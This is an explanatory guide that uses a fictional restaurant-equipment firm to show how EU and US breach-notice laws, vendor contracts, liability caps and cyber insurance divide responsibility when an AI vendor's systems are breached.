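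Calder can protect itself against such corrections by not relying on a vendor's early account when a precaution takes little effort. Revoking an extra token takes minutes, so Calder should revoke all of a vendor's connections at the first notice, even if the vendor names only one. Rebuilding twenty machines takes much more work, so it makes sense to wait for better information before doing that, provided the machines are offline.

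Calder should also write down which decisions depend on what the vendor told it. If it left a machine alone because the vendor reported a two-hour exposure, and the vendor later extends that period, Calder will know which machine to check again. It should also save a copy of each notice. LiteLLM left its early statements online and added dated corrections, but another vendor might replace the text.

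## Who has to give notice, and who pays?

When an AI vendor loses personal data in Europe, its customer usually has to tell the regulator and the people affected. The customer also tends to bear most of a large loss, because vendors' contracts often cap their liability at about a year's fees.

### One breach under the GDPR

Suppose Calder opens a branch in Lisbon, and a thief copies the branch's complaints from the integrator's servers. The emails name hotel guests and staff, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies. It treats Calder as the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the integrator as a processor, which handles the data for Calder. The official text, published in English by UODO, Poland's data protection authority, sets out three duties:

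1. **Vendor to customer.** The integrator must tell Calder "without undue delay" after it becomes aware of the breach (Article 33(2)). The article sets no limit in hours.
2. **Customer to regulator.** Calder must tell the data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware (Article 33(1)). It can skip this only if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
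3. **Customer to the people affected.** Calder must tell the guests and staff without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk (Article 34). It doesn't have to if, for example, encryption makes the data unreadable to the thief.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, generally considers a customer aware of a breach once its vendor has reported it. If the integrator finds the breach on Monday morning and tells Calder on Wednesday morning, Calder has until Saturday morning to notify its regulator.

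Each additional company in the chain delays notice further. If the thief got in through the integrator's model host, the host has to tell the integrator before the integrator can tell Calder. Mixpanel took sixteen days to give OpenAI the dataset that identified the affected users.

Article 33(4) lets Calder file its report before it has all the facts and supply the rest in stages. A report filed after 72 hours must explain the delay. Vendors' early accounts change so often that Calder would do better to file an incomplete report on time.

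The vendor's contract must require it to help Calder with these reports, and if the vendor hires another processor that fails to protect the data, the vendor remains fully liable to Calder for that failure (Article 28). If the vendor used the complaints to train its own model without Calder's instructions, the GDPR would treat it as the controller for that use. The vendor would then itself have to report a breach of the training data to the regulator.

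Under Article 82, people who suffer harm can claim compensation from Calder or the integrator. A processor is liable only if it broke the rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If both companies are responsible, each is liable to the victim for the full amount, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear of misuse can count as harm, so a guest might have a claim before any fraud takes place.

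These deadlines may be loosened. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. Member states agreed their own position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their version would also extend deadlines and revise which breaches companies must report, but no duty has changed yet, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The next step is negotiation with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

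### Extra reports for banks and essential services

A bank that used the same integrator would also have to report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also covers insurers and other financial firms. Operators of essential services, such as power companies and hospitals, have similar duties under the NIS2 directive. Each EU country has to write NIS2 into its own law, so details vary.

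| | GDPR | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a report** | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | A major technology incident | An incident with a significant impact on the service |
| **First report** | Within 72 hours of awareness, where feasible | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours of awareness | Within 24 hours of awareness |
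| **Second report** | Further details as they emerge | Within 72 hours of the first report | Within 72 hours of awareness |
| **Final report** | No fixed date | Within a month of the latest second-stage report | Within a month of the second report |
| **Who else to tell** | People at high risk | Clients whose financial interests are affected | Users of the service, where appropriate |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the DORA time limits. If the bank learns of the breach at 09:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00, its first report is due by 19:00. If it doesn't classify the breach as major until Wednesday, it has four hours from then. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller financial firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can't do this for their first two reports.

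The bank can pay someone else to file the reports, but it remains fully responsible for them, according to DORA's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It must also keep a register of its technology contracts, which should help it find out faster whether it uses a breached vendor.

The text of NIS2 on EUR-Lex requires companies to consider their direct suppliers' security practices. A company could therefore examine its integrator carefully and still know little about the integrator's model host. NIS2 also provides that reporting alone doesn't increase a company's liability, which removes one reason not to report.

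Calder sells restaurant equipment, so it probably has to report only under the GDPR. Some of its vendors may fall under NIS2, which covers cloud providers and companies that manage other firms' computer systems.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act puts further duties on companies that use high-risk AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Calder's complaints assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk.

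According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the user of such a tool must monitor it and keep the logs under the user's control for at least six months. A user with reason to think that normal use could put people's health, safety or rights at risk must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system. A user that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the vendor has the main duty to report serious incidents, under Article 73.

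Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to an outcome such as death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A theft of data doesn't automatically qualify. If an attacker altered the hiring tool so that it rejected applicants of one ethnic group, that very likely would.

The duties on users were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

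A hiring tool already on the market when these rules start applying to such tools is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors update AI products constantly, so they and their customers may well disagree about which updates count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

### Why customers need their own evidence

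After the TanStack attack, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that customer data was compromised. In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma argues that a customer shouldn't treat such a statement as its whole record of an incident. A vendor can describe what happened on its own systems, but the customer has to establish what happened on the systems it controls. Sharma says customers need an orderly way to decide whether a supply-chain attack is a serious incident under the AI Act, and doesn't claim that every such attack is one.

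The argument is sound, but the postponement makes the AI Act a weak reason to act on it now. The GDPR is a better reason because Article 33(5) already requires companies to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report, and to record its effects and what they did about it.

Calder's file on the TanStack attack could be short. It would contain OpenAI's notice with the date, a search for the affected packages, the versions of OpenAI's apps on staff computers, and a note of who decided that no report was necessary and why. Writing it on the day might take an hour, but a year later many of the logs would be gone and Calder might be unable to reconstruct it.

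### The United States has many smaller rules

The United States has no single equivalent of the GDPR, but all fifty states have breach-notice laws. These generally require a vendor that holds someone else's data to tell the owner, and the owner to tell the people affected. California has given companies 30 days to tell residents since January 2026, while Texas allows 60 days and some states don't set a specific number of days.

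These laws usually cover fewer kinds of data than the GDPR. The theft of a name with a Social Security number or bank login would trigger them, but the theft of a hotel manager's name and work email usually wouldn't. In most states, companies probably wouldn't have had to notify most of the sales contacts whose data was stolen through Klue.

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They can't unreasonably delay that decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted these rules in 2023. They cover systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at a vendor can count.

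Financial regulators are stricter about vendors:

- **Brokers and investment advisers:** the SEC's amended Regulation S-P requires them to make sure that vendors report breaches of customer data to them within 72 hours. It has applied to larger firms since December 2025.
- **Banks:** under a federal rule in effect since 2022, they must tell their regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours, and their vendors must warn them of serious disruptions as soon as possible.
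- **Financial firms licensed in New York:** they must report certain incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, including incidents at vendors. In October 2025 the department also advised them to consider contract terms on how vendors may use AI and whether they may train models on the firm's data. That advice added no new legal requirements.

### How a contract divides the loss

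Notice laws mostly settle who has to speak. When a customer wants its vendor to pay, the contract usually matters more:

| Term | What it does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability cap** | Sets the most the vendor will pay | The cap may be tiny compared with the loss |
| **Indemnity** | Makes the vendor cover claims that other people bring against the customer | It may cover copyright claims but not security breaches, or fall under the same cap |
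| **Notice clause** | Sets a deadline for telling the customer, such as 48 hours | The deadline may start only when the vendor has "confirmed" the breach |
| **Audit right** | Lets the customer inspect the vendor's security | The vendor may offer an old certificate instead |
| **Subcontractor clause** | Controls which other companies may handle the data | The customer may have only a few days to object to a new one |

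Banks in the EU get some of these terms by law. Article 30 of DORA requires contracts to oblige the vendor to help during an incident, either free or at a price fixed in advance. Contracts for important services must also give the bank unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor. The GDPR gives Calder a right to audits and a say over new subcontractors when personal data is involved, but doesn't set the cap.

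A contract also binds only the companies that signed it. Vercel's customers, for example, had no contract with Context.ai. People whose data is stolen haven't agreed to any of the caps, so they can still claim the full amount from Calder even if Calder can recover very little from its vendor.

### What a cap of one year's fees leaves unpaid

Suppose Calder pays its integrator $60,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Both figures are invented. If the vendor is at fault:

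Calder's share = loss − (the loss or the cap, whichever is smaller)

| Calder's loss | Calder's share with a cap of one year's fees | Calder's share with a cap of five years' fees |
|---|---|---|
| **$50,000** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **$400,000** | $340,000 (85%) | $100,000 (25%) |
| **$4.99 million** | $4.93 million (99%) | $4.69 million (94%) |

The largest loss in the table is IBM's 2026 average, as reported by ComplexDiscovery. A breach would probably cost a company of Calder's size far less. The cap would have to equal about 83 years of fees to cover the IBM figure in full. Some vendors will negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, which helps much more with a medium-sized loss than with one this large.

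Many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The exclusion doesn't change the amount recovered on a $4.99 million loss if the remaining costs still exceed the cap. But if cancelled orders account for $35,000 of a $50,000 loss, Calder may recover only $15,000.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for caps. If the vendor in the earlier example charged each of the 700 customers $60,000 a year, its annual revenue would be $42 million. Covering their $47 million in losses would take more than a year's revenue and might bankrupt the vendor, which could leave customers with less. With the cap, the vendor would owe $16 million. The 650 customers with small losses would recover everything, while the five with the worst losses would together recover $300,000 of their $25 million.

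A cap of this kind therefore protects customers least when their losses are largest. Calder would probably gain more by reducing the integrator's access than by spending months negotiating a higher cap.

### Free software usually comes with no promise to pay

Open-source licences commonly provide the software "as is", with no warranty and no liability for damage. A company that downloaded the free LiteLLM package in March probably has no claim against its maker under the licence. A company that also bought a support contract might have a claim, depending on the contract's terms.

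That seems fair to a volunteer who earns nothing from the package, but it means a commercial vendor that builds on free code can't pass the loss on to the people who wrote it. Calder should check that its contract makes the vendor responsible for all the code in the product, including code the vendor didn't write.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. It won't help Calder much, because it covers harm to individuals, not companies' losses. It also exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied as part of a business.

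### The Drift and Mercor lawsuits

In autumn 2025, people whose data had been stolen from companies' Salesforce accounts began suing Salesforce in federal court in California. Some of the thefts came through Drift and others through a separate campaign of fraudulent phone calls, so the suits don't isolate the question of who should pay when a vendor's tokens are stolen. The Drift attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, which gives the company an obvious defence. The plaintiffs could answer that Salesforce should have noticed unusual copying across so many accounts.

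Contractors sued Mercor in 2026 over its handling of their data, although Mercor was itself a victim of the LiteLLM attack. LiteLLM's licence may leave Mercor with no one from whom to recover its costs. Mercor notified affected experts more than two months after the intrusion ended.

Plaintiffs in US federal courts have to show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough to claim damages. A contractor who has suffered identity fraud is therefore in a stronger position than one who only fears it. But the contractor still has to connect the fraud to this breach, which is difficult if other companies have exposed the same Social Security number.

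### What insurers cover

A cyber insurance policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers, notices to the people affected and some claims against the customer. It often covers these costs when the breach began at a vendor, provided the customer's own data was involved.

Cover for lost income is less certain. Cover for a vendor's outage, which insurers call dependent business interruption, often has a lower limit and starts only after a waiting period of perhaps eight or twelve hours. Some policies cover only vendors the customer has named. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one failure at a shared model host could lead thousands of customers to file claims on the same day.

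If Calder disconnects a vendor as a precaution, its insurer might argue that Calder caused the outage. Calder should ask about this before it buys the policy. It should also ask about LLMjacking, since a large bill for stolen AI use may count as neither a data breach nor lost income.

Exclusions for AI have so far appeared mainly outside cyber insurance. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. If similar wording spread to cyber policies, an insurer could refuse a claim over an ordinary stolen token because the vendor that lost it sold an AI product.

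Suppose Calder has a $2 million cyber policy that pays at most $500,000 for breaches that begin at a vendor. After a $4.99 million loss, Calder would receive $60,000 from the integrator and $500,000 from the insurer, and pay the remaining $4.43 million itself. If the full $2 million limit applied to vendor breaches, Calder would pay $2.93 million.
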